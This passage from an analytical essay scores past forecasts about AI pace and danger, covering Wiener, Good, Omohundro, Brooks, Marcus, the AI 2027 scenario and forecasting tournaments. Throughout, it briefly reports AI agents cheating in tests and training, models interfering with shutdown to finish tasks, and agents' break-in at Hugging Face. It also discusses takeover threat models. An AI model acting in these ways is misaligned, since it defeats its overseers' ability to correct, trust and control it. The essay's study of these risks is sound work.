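This refutes Good's forecast, which gave a date, but not the other warnings, because they were about machines more capable than any that yet exist. When Samuel gave his verdict in 1981, computers could not have taken control of anything, so their not having done so was hardly a test of Wiener's fear. Better evidence against it would be a long period in which machines that outperformed people at most kinds of work had a lot of freedom, and people could still correct them whenever they needed to.

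The lack of a refutation also does not count in the warnings' favour, because no event can disprove a warning of disaster that gives no date. A disaster could prove such a warning right, though if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record that.

Evidence for the mechanisms makes the predicted outcomes somewhat more plausible, but opening a forbidden file is far from taking over. To take over, a machine would have to be capable enough, persist, and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. So far people have usually noticed the misbehaviour and have sometimes reduced it through training. Both sides can fairly cite the same incidents, since the misbehaviour did happen and people contained it.

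In the table, the weaker of the two claims about self-protection is the one that Armstrong and colleagues drew from Omohundro's paper.

| Author | Part | Claim | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | Mechanism | A machine may pursue its set purpose in ways its makers do not want | Held up | AI agents cheat in tests and have done so in training |
| Wiener, 1960 | Mechanism | It may act too fast for people to step in | Held up | The market fall of May 2010 |
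| Wiener, 1960 | Outcome | Machines come to dominate people | Undecided | It has not happened, and he gave no date |
| Samuel, 1960 | Reply | A machine's intentions are only the programmer's, or follow from them | Failed | Trained models knowingly act against their instructions |
| Samuel, 1964 | Reply | People must understand how a thing is done before a machine can do it | Failed | Engineers built language models without that understanding |
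| Good, 1965 | Mechanism | Machines can design better machines | Held up | They already contribute, though people direct the work |
| Good, 1965 | Mechanism | This leads to an intelligence explosion | Undecided | No ultraintelligent machine exists |
| Good, 1965 | Outcome | An ultraintelligent machine exists by 2000 | Failed | None did |
| Good, 1965 | Outcome | Human survival depends on building one early | Failed | People have survived without one |
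| Omohundro, 2008 | Mechanism | Self-protection can arise from an unrelated goal | Held up | Some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Mechanism | Almost every sufficiently advanced system will protect itself unless people counteract it | Undecided | Behaviour varies with the model and the wording |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Mechanism | Such systems will also seek resources | Undecided | Only isolated cases so far |
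| Omohundro, 2008 | Outcome | Advanced systems with harmless goals do serious harm | Undecided | No system is yet as capable as those he described |

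## Who dissents on AI risk today, and how have they done so far?

Some critics of the AI companies say that the companies underestimate the danger of what they are building. Others say that the companies, and usually the first group of critics too, exaggerate how fast AI is advancing or how dangerous it is. Both groups include leading researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, but LeCun thinks the other two exaggerate the danger.

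### Those who think the danger is underestimated

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and other researchers warned that companies were turning to systems that act on their own and pursue goals, and that people might irreversibly lose control of such systems. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety and asked companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to it.

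Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks of AI. In December 2024 he told the BBC that he estimated a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell blames the risk on giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes machines that are unsure what people want, and so have a reason to let people correct them or switch them off. In October 2026 Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

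Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more certain. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. The claim has no date, and the only direct test would be to build such a superintelligence, which they want nobody to do.

### Those who think the danger or the pace is exaggerated

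In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote a short article for *Scientific American*, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people evolved a drive to dominate each other, and that a machine that didn't evolve that way would lack it. LeCun also thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes machines that learn to predict the consequences of actions, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds them.

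Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They distinguish between inventing methods, turning them into products, and the slower process of organisations adopting those products, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They take accidents, misuse and inequality seriously but consider the loss of control to a superintelligence speculative. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who can build AI.

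The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, also thinks people confuse the speeds of research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the whole economy. He has worked in AI since 1976 and calls the current hype the craziest he has seen. In his view, a language model gives something that "sounds like an answer", so most of the useful work is in building mechanisms to keep it under control.

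Gary Marcus, a psychologist who once ran an AI company, fits neither group well. He doubts that language models can be made reliable, but he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and he demands strict regulation in his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). These positions are consistent, because an unreliable system can do plenty of harm if people trust it.

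### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight on 1 January 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Few critics have made their claims so easy to check. In most of the predictions, he said that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks declared seven more of them correct ahead of time.

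Many of his predictions have held up. He said that driverless taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025, and Waymo, the market leader, served five in 2025. He also said that no robot would carry parcels from a van to inside a front door, or help elderly people with several physical tasks, before 2028. He knows of no convincing demonstration of either. Nobody can confirm those two predictions until the end of 2027, but they look likely to hold.

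Brooks deserves more credit than a constant naysayer, even though a "no earlier than" prediction also fails only if something arrives early. This is because he gave different dates for different tasks, at a time when company leaders were promising most of them much sooner. Some of his dates also proved too early, a mistake a constant naysayer never makes.

Two of the marks Brooks gives himself are too generous. He predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. That prediction failed in June 2024, when Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco. Brooks files this under "hemming and hawing", because Waymo's staff can send instructions to a car that needs help and other workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. Waymo's cars do sometimes depend on this help.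 During a power cut in December 2025, they blocked junctions all over San Francisco while they waited for people to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But these people advise the cars and do not drive them. In the same review, Brooks also agreed to count Waymo-style services towards a prediction about fifty cities, where counting them could not hurt his record.

Brooks also predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling that prediction. But deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and Brooks explains that language models are built on such networks. The prediction could still come true by the end of 2027.

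He may have judged another of his predictions too harshly. He expected conversational agents with long-term context to be in general use by 2025, then marked this as too optimistic because language models have no memory beyond the text in front of them. But since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations, which seems close to what he predicted.

### What machines would never learn

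In a January 2022 podcast interview, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which everyone knows will move if you push the table. He said that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, could correctly predict that the object would move. Its training data may have included a transcript of the interview, but models also answer correctly about other objects and surfaces. LeCun wrongly assumed that a network can learn a fact only if it is stated somewhere. His broader claim, that language models are a dead end for reaching human-level AI, is still undecided.

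A bet about image generators began that same year. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew attractive pictures but muddled complicated requests, for example by putting lipstick meant for a fox on the astronaut holding the fox. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought a few months of research would fix this. Vitor, a reader, thought that truly fixing it was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the best program available on 1 June 2025 would get five prompts, such as a request for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven sits on a woman's shoulder and holds a key. It could make ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was right in every detail.

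Alexander claimed victory after three months. Professional image raters disagreed and gave the program one out of five, and in January 2024 they gave a newer program two out of five. Forecasters were overconfident too. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%, but the question resolved "no". At the deadline, ChatGPT's image generator got all five right, and the judge both sides had agreed on gave Alexander the win.

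So Vitor lost the bet, but Alexander's guess of a few months was also wrong. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specific terms but denied that programs had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Alexander admitted that the program still failed on a harder prompt. By April 2026, Willison (2026) had a picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle, with a police car chasing them and a road sign that the prompt hadn't asked for. The claim that programs don't "truly" compose cannot be scored, because someone can always write a longer prompt.

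### Marcus's lists

In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if there were no human-level AI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 and named five things that AI would not be able to do by then:

- follow a film and explain what is going on in it;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
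- convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would have won if AI managed three of them, but he never took up the offer.

Marcus's prediction about proofs has failed. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that its AI agents, under staff direction, had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. "Any proof" could strictly mean every proof, but a more demanding example would be hard to find. No robot can yet cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The verdict on the other three tasks depends heavily on the meaning of "reliably" and "bug-free". Metaculus forecasts a 97% chance that AI will manage more than two of the five before 2030, so Marcus's overall bet looks weak but remains open.

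Marcus got better terms in his later bet. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. If it can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Three of the tasks are very hard: a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one of them. At these odds, the bet is worth making for Marcus if his chance of winning is above 1 in 11, while Brundage needs a chance above 10 in 11. Marcus's willingness to bet is therefore weak evidence of how confident he was.

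Marcus's main claim is that scaling up training data alone would not cure hallucinations (confident false statements) or faulty reasoning, a view from 2022 that he restated in a comment at Astral Codex Ten. That has held up. Models reason far better than they did in 2022, but developers got much of the improvement by rewarding correct answers in training and letting models work through a problem at length before answering. Because the claim is about only one method, it gives no reason to expect progress to slow, though Marcus sometimes wrote as if it did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that followed within about a year, and that Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy".

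### How those who warn have done

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. This did not happen within five years. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since his remark. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women provides some evidence for the direction. Breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and cut the number of readings by 44%, but radiologists still made the decisions.

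Yudkowsky has a longer record of bold forecasts. Ben Garfinkel collected several in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999, at about twenty, Yudkowsky wrongly expected nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet "no later than 2010". In 2001 he thought, also wrongly, that an AI built by his own small team would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

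In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who have a crucial insight and write an AI that rewrites itself. When Hanson pressed him, he said that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge. Progress since then has relied on enormous amounts of computing power and data, as Garfinkel points out, so Yudkowsky's picture looks wrong. But the claim is still undecided under strict scoring, because nobody has yet built the kind of AI he described.

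Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. One example in Yudkowsky's favor is a public disagreement from early 2022. He gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it 8%. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, though both had thought it unlikely.

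The researcher Richard Ngo objected that most people without embarrassing forecasts have never made a big claim, and that for anyone working on new ideas "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Garfinkel replied that being original is different from judging probabilities well. He conceded that he should have explained how he chose his examples, and said he might drop the one about whether an intelligent system must pursue consistent goals.

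Daniel Kokotajlo's record is much better. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the near future. It included popular chatbots, models that reason step by step in text, American controls on chip exports and, by 2026, widely used AI assistants. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that a reader who didn't notice the date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Some of his forecasts were too slow. He had AI matching experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a program from Meta was playing at about that level in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into hostile territories more completely than it has.

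Kokotajlo's next scenario, written with Alexander and colleagues, was *AI 2027* (2025), in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by members of the same team, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of fixing software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Averaging the individual predictions, a different way of combining the measures, gives 75% instead of 65%. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the 65% figure to about 75% in July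 2026.

By November the scenario looked too slow on one important measure. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. These comparisons depend on METR's estimate, which ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

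In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner also predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of his main predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that openly available models would fall far behind.

### Superforecasters and experts

These records belong to people who became known for their opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more systematic test, a forecasting tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", who had excellent records on shorter-term questions, mostly about world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

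Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* gives the results. Four questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests, and both groups expected far too little. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
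| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is treated as a forecast of an event that happened, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. But AI did surprisingly well on these four questions, so they favor anyone who expects rapid progress. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a formula that predicted no change. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide.

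The experts also worried more than the superforecasters. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Within the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so those who saw the progress coming aren't necessarily right about the danger too.

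Underestimating AI has been common since then. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one, the Riemann hypothesis, in September 2026. The Lean community certified the proof that November, after he wrote. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most, and that company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. He has some stake in this conclusion, because he argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might come by 2030. But he reports his own forecasting errors too, such as giving AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He also notes that AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or economic output, which is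 what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

### The departures of 2026

Some of the strongest recent warnings have come from people leaving AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

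On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July. He said talking to METR was his job. In a published letter, the three say Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

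*Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) highlights the researchers' fear of a "chilling" effect on the remaining staff. Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the alleged policy violations, because the evidence is inside the company.

Outsiders can learn something from a resignation, because people who work at a laboratory see unreleased models, internal test results and incidents that the public may hear about months later or never. Those who leave in protest also usually give up money and a career, so they probably mean what they say. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand and let him keep the shares.

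But sincere critics can still be wrong. Kokotajlo's forecasts are worth taking seriously because of the scenario he wrote before he joined OpenAI, and he would have been just as sincere if it had been badly wrong. Inside knowledge helps most with claims about what a company has done, such as whether it skipped a test, and other people can sometimes check these. It helps much less with a claim about human extinction, a conclusion Yudkowsky reached without ever working at one of these companies.

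Departures are also an unreliable measure of how many people think the risk is high. Hubinger thinks it is very high and stays, presumably because he believes he can reduce it from inside. He and Coxon may disagree less about the danger than about what a worried person should do. Dismissals are even harder to interpret because the three researchers did not choose to leave, although they took a risk by publishing their letter.

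### Pace and danger

Nearly all the claims that can be judged so far are about pace. Sceptics who said that a type of program would never learn something have mostly been proved wrong, often within three years, but those who said that robots would be slow to reach homes and streets have mostly been right. In the 2000s, people who warn of danger expected progress far too soon, but more recently they have been closer to the truth than most forecasters.

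The claims about danger have hardly been tested, and a few years without a disaster would do little to test them. If Hinton's higher figure of 20% is right and the risk is spread evenly over thirty years, the chance of getting through the first two years safely is 0.8 to the power of 2/30, or about 98.5%. Someone who thinks the risk is zero would put that chance at 100%, so two safe years barely favour one view over the other. The reassuring claims have hardly been tested either. LeCun and Zador's argument that machines would have no drive to dominate barely applies to machines that resist being switched off only to finish a task, as some models have done in experiments.

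A few people now give shorter horizons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety has improved. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2027, that will count against him more than two quiet years count against Hinton, though it won't prove him wrong, because he called a takeover only possible.

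| About | Claim | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | No driverless taxis in ten major US cities before 2025 (Brooks, 2018) | Held up | Waymo served five in 2025 |
| Pace | No driverless taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 (Brooks, 2018) | Failed | Waymo in San Francisco from 2024 |
| Pace | No robots for parcel delivery indoors or general care of the elderly before 2028 (Brooks, 2018) | Undecided | Open until the end of 2027, but no sign of either |
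| Pace | Something beyond deep learning emerges by 2027 (Brooks, 2018) | Undecided | Language models are deep learning |
| Pace | Conversational agents with long-term context in use by 2025 (Brooks, 2018) | Held up | ChatGPT draws on past conversations |
| Pace | No model trained on text will learn that objects move with a table (LeCun, 2022) | Failed | GPT-3.5 answered correctly by 2023 |
| Pace | No image generator will pass the five-prompt test by June 2025 (Vitor, 2022) | Failed | ChatGPT got all five |
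| Pace | A few months of research will fix the problem (Alexander, 2022) | Failed | It took about three years |
| Pace | AI will not convert any published proof into checkable form by 2029 (Marcus, 2022) | Failed | A 15,000-page proof in 2026 |
| Pace | AI will do at most two of five listed tasks by 2029 (Marcus, 2022) | Undecided | One done, three disputed |
| Pace | AI will do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 (Marcus, 2024) | Undecided | A year left |
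| Pace | More training data alone will not cure hallucination and faulty reasoning (Marcus, 2022) | Held up | Developers needed other methods |
| Pace | AI will take decades to transform the economy (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) | Undecided | Small effects so far |
| Pace | Deep learning will outdo radiologists within five years (Hinton, 2016) | Failed | It had not by 2021 |
| Pace | His team's AI surpasses people between 2005 and 2020 (Yudkowsky, 2001) | Failed | It built no such AI |
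| Pace | Chatbots, chip controls and widely used AI assistants by 2026 (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Held up | All three exist |
| Pace | 85% on a software test by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | Failed | The best score was 74.5% |
| Pace | AI becomes superintelligent during 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Undecided | The year has not begun |
| Danger | World-destroying nanotechnology by 2010 (Yudkowsky, 1999) | Failed | None exists |
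| Danger | Superintelligence built with current methods kills everyone (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) | Undecided | Nobody has built one |
| Danger | A 10–20% chance of extinction within thirty years (Hinton, 2024) | Undecided | Open until 2054 |
| Danger | Machines will have no drive to dominate (LeCun and Zador, 2019) | Undecided | Some models resist shutdown, but none has sought power over people |

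## How much does a past record tell about a new warning?

Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do, and Wiener was right that a machine might pursue its set purpose in ways its makers did not want. Neither fact shows whether Hinton is right about extinction. Using past critics' records to judge his warning requires assuming that people who judged an earlier question well, or people like them, will judge a new one well too. Psychologists have identified conditions under which experts' judgement deserves this kind of trust, and AI risk meets few of them.

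### When experts judge well

How much a past record tells depends largely on the task. Shanteau (1992) reviewed research on many professions in *Competence in experts*. Livestock judges, test pilots, astronomers and insurance analysts judged well, while stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts judged badly. The successful groups mostly faced repetitive, predictable problems and found out whether they had been right. The others more often had to predict human behaviour in varied cases, with little feedback. Auditors appeared on both lists, because someone who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be poor at spotting fraud.

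Gary Klein, who had spent his career admiring experts' intuition, and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his documenting its failures, reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that people develop skilled intuition only where there are reliable signs of what will happen and where they get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it. By contrast, an early 20th-century doctor kept correctly predicting which patients would get typhoid because he was infecting them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. Both the nurses and the doctor could feel sure of their judgement, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone's intuition is skilled.

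An AI engineer often learns within days whether a training method works, but nobody has had any feedback on whether people can control a superintelligent machine. The first clear result might come too late to learn from. When Armstrong and colleagues applied Shanteau's list of features that help or hinder expert judgement to forecasts of human-level AI, the only clearly favourable feature was that people expect such forecasts to contain errors. Someone who has built neural networks for forty years may therefore be very good at building them but have very little skill at estimating the chance of extinction. Hinton's radiology forecast was a mistake of this kind, because he knew what networks could do with images but not how hospitals would use them.

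The best-known evidence on long-range judgement comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a formula that predicted more of the same. The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications or access to classified information. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything and were very sure of themselves, did worse than chance, while "foxes", who combined several approaches and doubted their conclusions, did modestly better.

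Kahneman and Klein took Tetlock's results to mean that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject that reading because the original study did not cover periods longer than five years. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The evidence is limited because the groups were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The specialists' advantage also depended on how history turned out, since a nuclear war before 2022 would have erased it. One AI catastrophe could similarly ruin the reputation of today's optimists.

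AI risk is probably a harder subject than nuclear proliferation. Specialists on proliferation can study countries that built a bomb and countries that gave up trying, but there is no past case of people losing control of a superintelligent machine. People who are good at one-year forecasts can also miscalculate risk over longer periods. A steady risk of 1% a year compounds to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but some people average the yearly figures and answer 1%.

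### Why critics' records are hard to use

People remember some critics and forget the rest. If 1,000 people each make a bold prediction with a 2% chance of coming true, about 20 of them will be right by luck, and those 20 will look like prophets afterwards. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous fifty years, although they did worse on average than foxes. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the better-known experts in his study did slightly worse than the others. Critics can also be remembered for their failures, as Dreyfus was when his defeat at chess became a favourite story among AI researchers. A fair sample would include everyone who made a forecast, as a tournament does, but nobody kept a complete list of AI's critics in the 1960s.

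There are also very few cases. Nine of the fourteen claims (64%) by sceptics who worked in the field held up. Even if those claims were a random sample, which they are not, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 87%. Adding older forecasts is of limited help because many are too imprecise to score, as Open Philanthropy points out.

Critics who share an argument provide little more evidence than one critic. Many of the people who now warn about losing control of AI rely on some version of Omohundro's argument about self-protection. If that argument is flawed, they are all wrong. The same is true of Searle, Brooks and LeCun, who were all reassured by the idea that machines lack malice or a drive to dominate. Pooling opinions helps when people make different mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical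 individual's, but pooling cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares.

Hansen and Tickner describe an expensive false alarm in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford asked leading flu experts whether to vaccinate the whole country. They voted unanimously to go ahead, but the epidemic never came. The experts had not reached their views independently, because the outbreak fitted three popular theories about when flu epidemics return.

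A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Most countries then signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and there are nine nuclear powers today. The treaty may have worked, or Kennedy may have been wrong. Programmers similarly spent years fixing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

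We can sometimes tell a warning that prevented harm from a false alarm by looking at what happened to people who ignored it. Italy and South Korea did much less to prepare their computers for 2000 and had few serious problems either, which suggests that other countries spent more than they needed to. Another way is to look for the early stages of the harm. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases called CFCs, used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, two years before governments agreed to cut production, so the warning was sound even though the worst never happened. Omohundro made an exception for drives that people counteract, so his claim will not have failed if developers train models to accept being switched off and the models then do.

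### What one alarm is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a warning should change someone's mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, so each has a 10% chance of being real. Critics warn of 60% of the real dangers and 20% of the other 900, which makes 60 correct warnings and 180 false ones. A danger they warn of therefore has a 60 ÷ 240 = 25% chance of being real. That is two and a half times the original 10%, but the warning is still probably wrong.

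An alarm multiplies the odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so the alarm raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. In the table, the hit rate stays at 60% and only the false-alarm rate changes.

| False-alarm rate | Probability after one alarm | After a second, independent alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 14% | 20% |
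| 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 5% | 57% | 94% |

If critics are as likely to raise an alarm about an imagined danger as about a real one, their warnings don't help us judge whether a danger is real, however many real dangers they catch. Catching more real dangers helps less than avoiding false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, a warning from critics who caught every real danger would raise the probability to only 36%. If they still caught 60% of real dangers but cut their false-alarm rate to 5%, a warning would raise it to 57%.

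The last column assumes that the second critic reached a conclusion independently. If the second critic repeats whatever the first one says, the second alarm would follow whether or not the danger was real, so the probability stays at 25%. Most cases fall in between. Suppose that after the first critic raises an alarm, the second joins in 80% of the time if the danger is real and 60% if it is not. The second alarm then raises the probability from 25% to about 31%.

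This also shows how little one can learn about a new warning from a historical record. Suppose that reading about past critics persuades someone that the false-alarm rate is 30% rather than 20%. That large change in their view of critics lowers the probability after one alarm only from 25% to 18%. It is also hard to estimate the false-alarm rate from past critics of AI, because most of them were predicting what machines could do, not warning of danger.

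### Warnings about other technologies

Other technologies have a longer history of warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examined fourteen hazards that people had been slow to act on. People reported injuries from radiation as early as 1896. The first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, but the European Union's ban did not take full effect until 2005. People can therefore take a century to act fully on a sound warning. The report can't be used to estimate how often warnings are sound, because the agency chose hazards that had already turned out to be real.

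The editors knew about this gap and asked industry representatives for cases where precautions had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For the second report, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and later science had shown, with high confidence, that it did not exist.

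| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Precaution created another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists found only later that the mechanism probably does not apply to people. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between".

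Their definition suits a study of regulation, but it leaves out many mistaken warnings. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but it is listed among the eleven cases that led to no regulation. If all eleven were wrong, the table would contain 15 mistaken warnings and 28 real risks. Some of the 32 uncertain cases have also come to look more like false alarms since 2013. For example, a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

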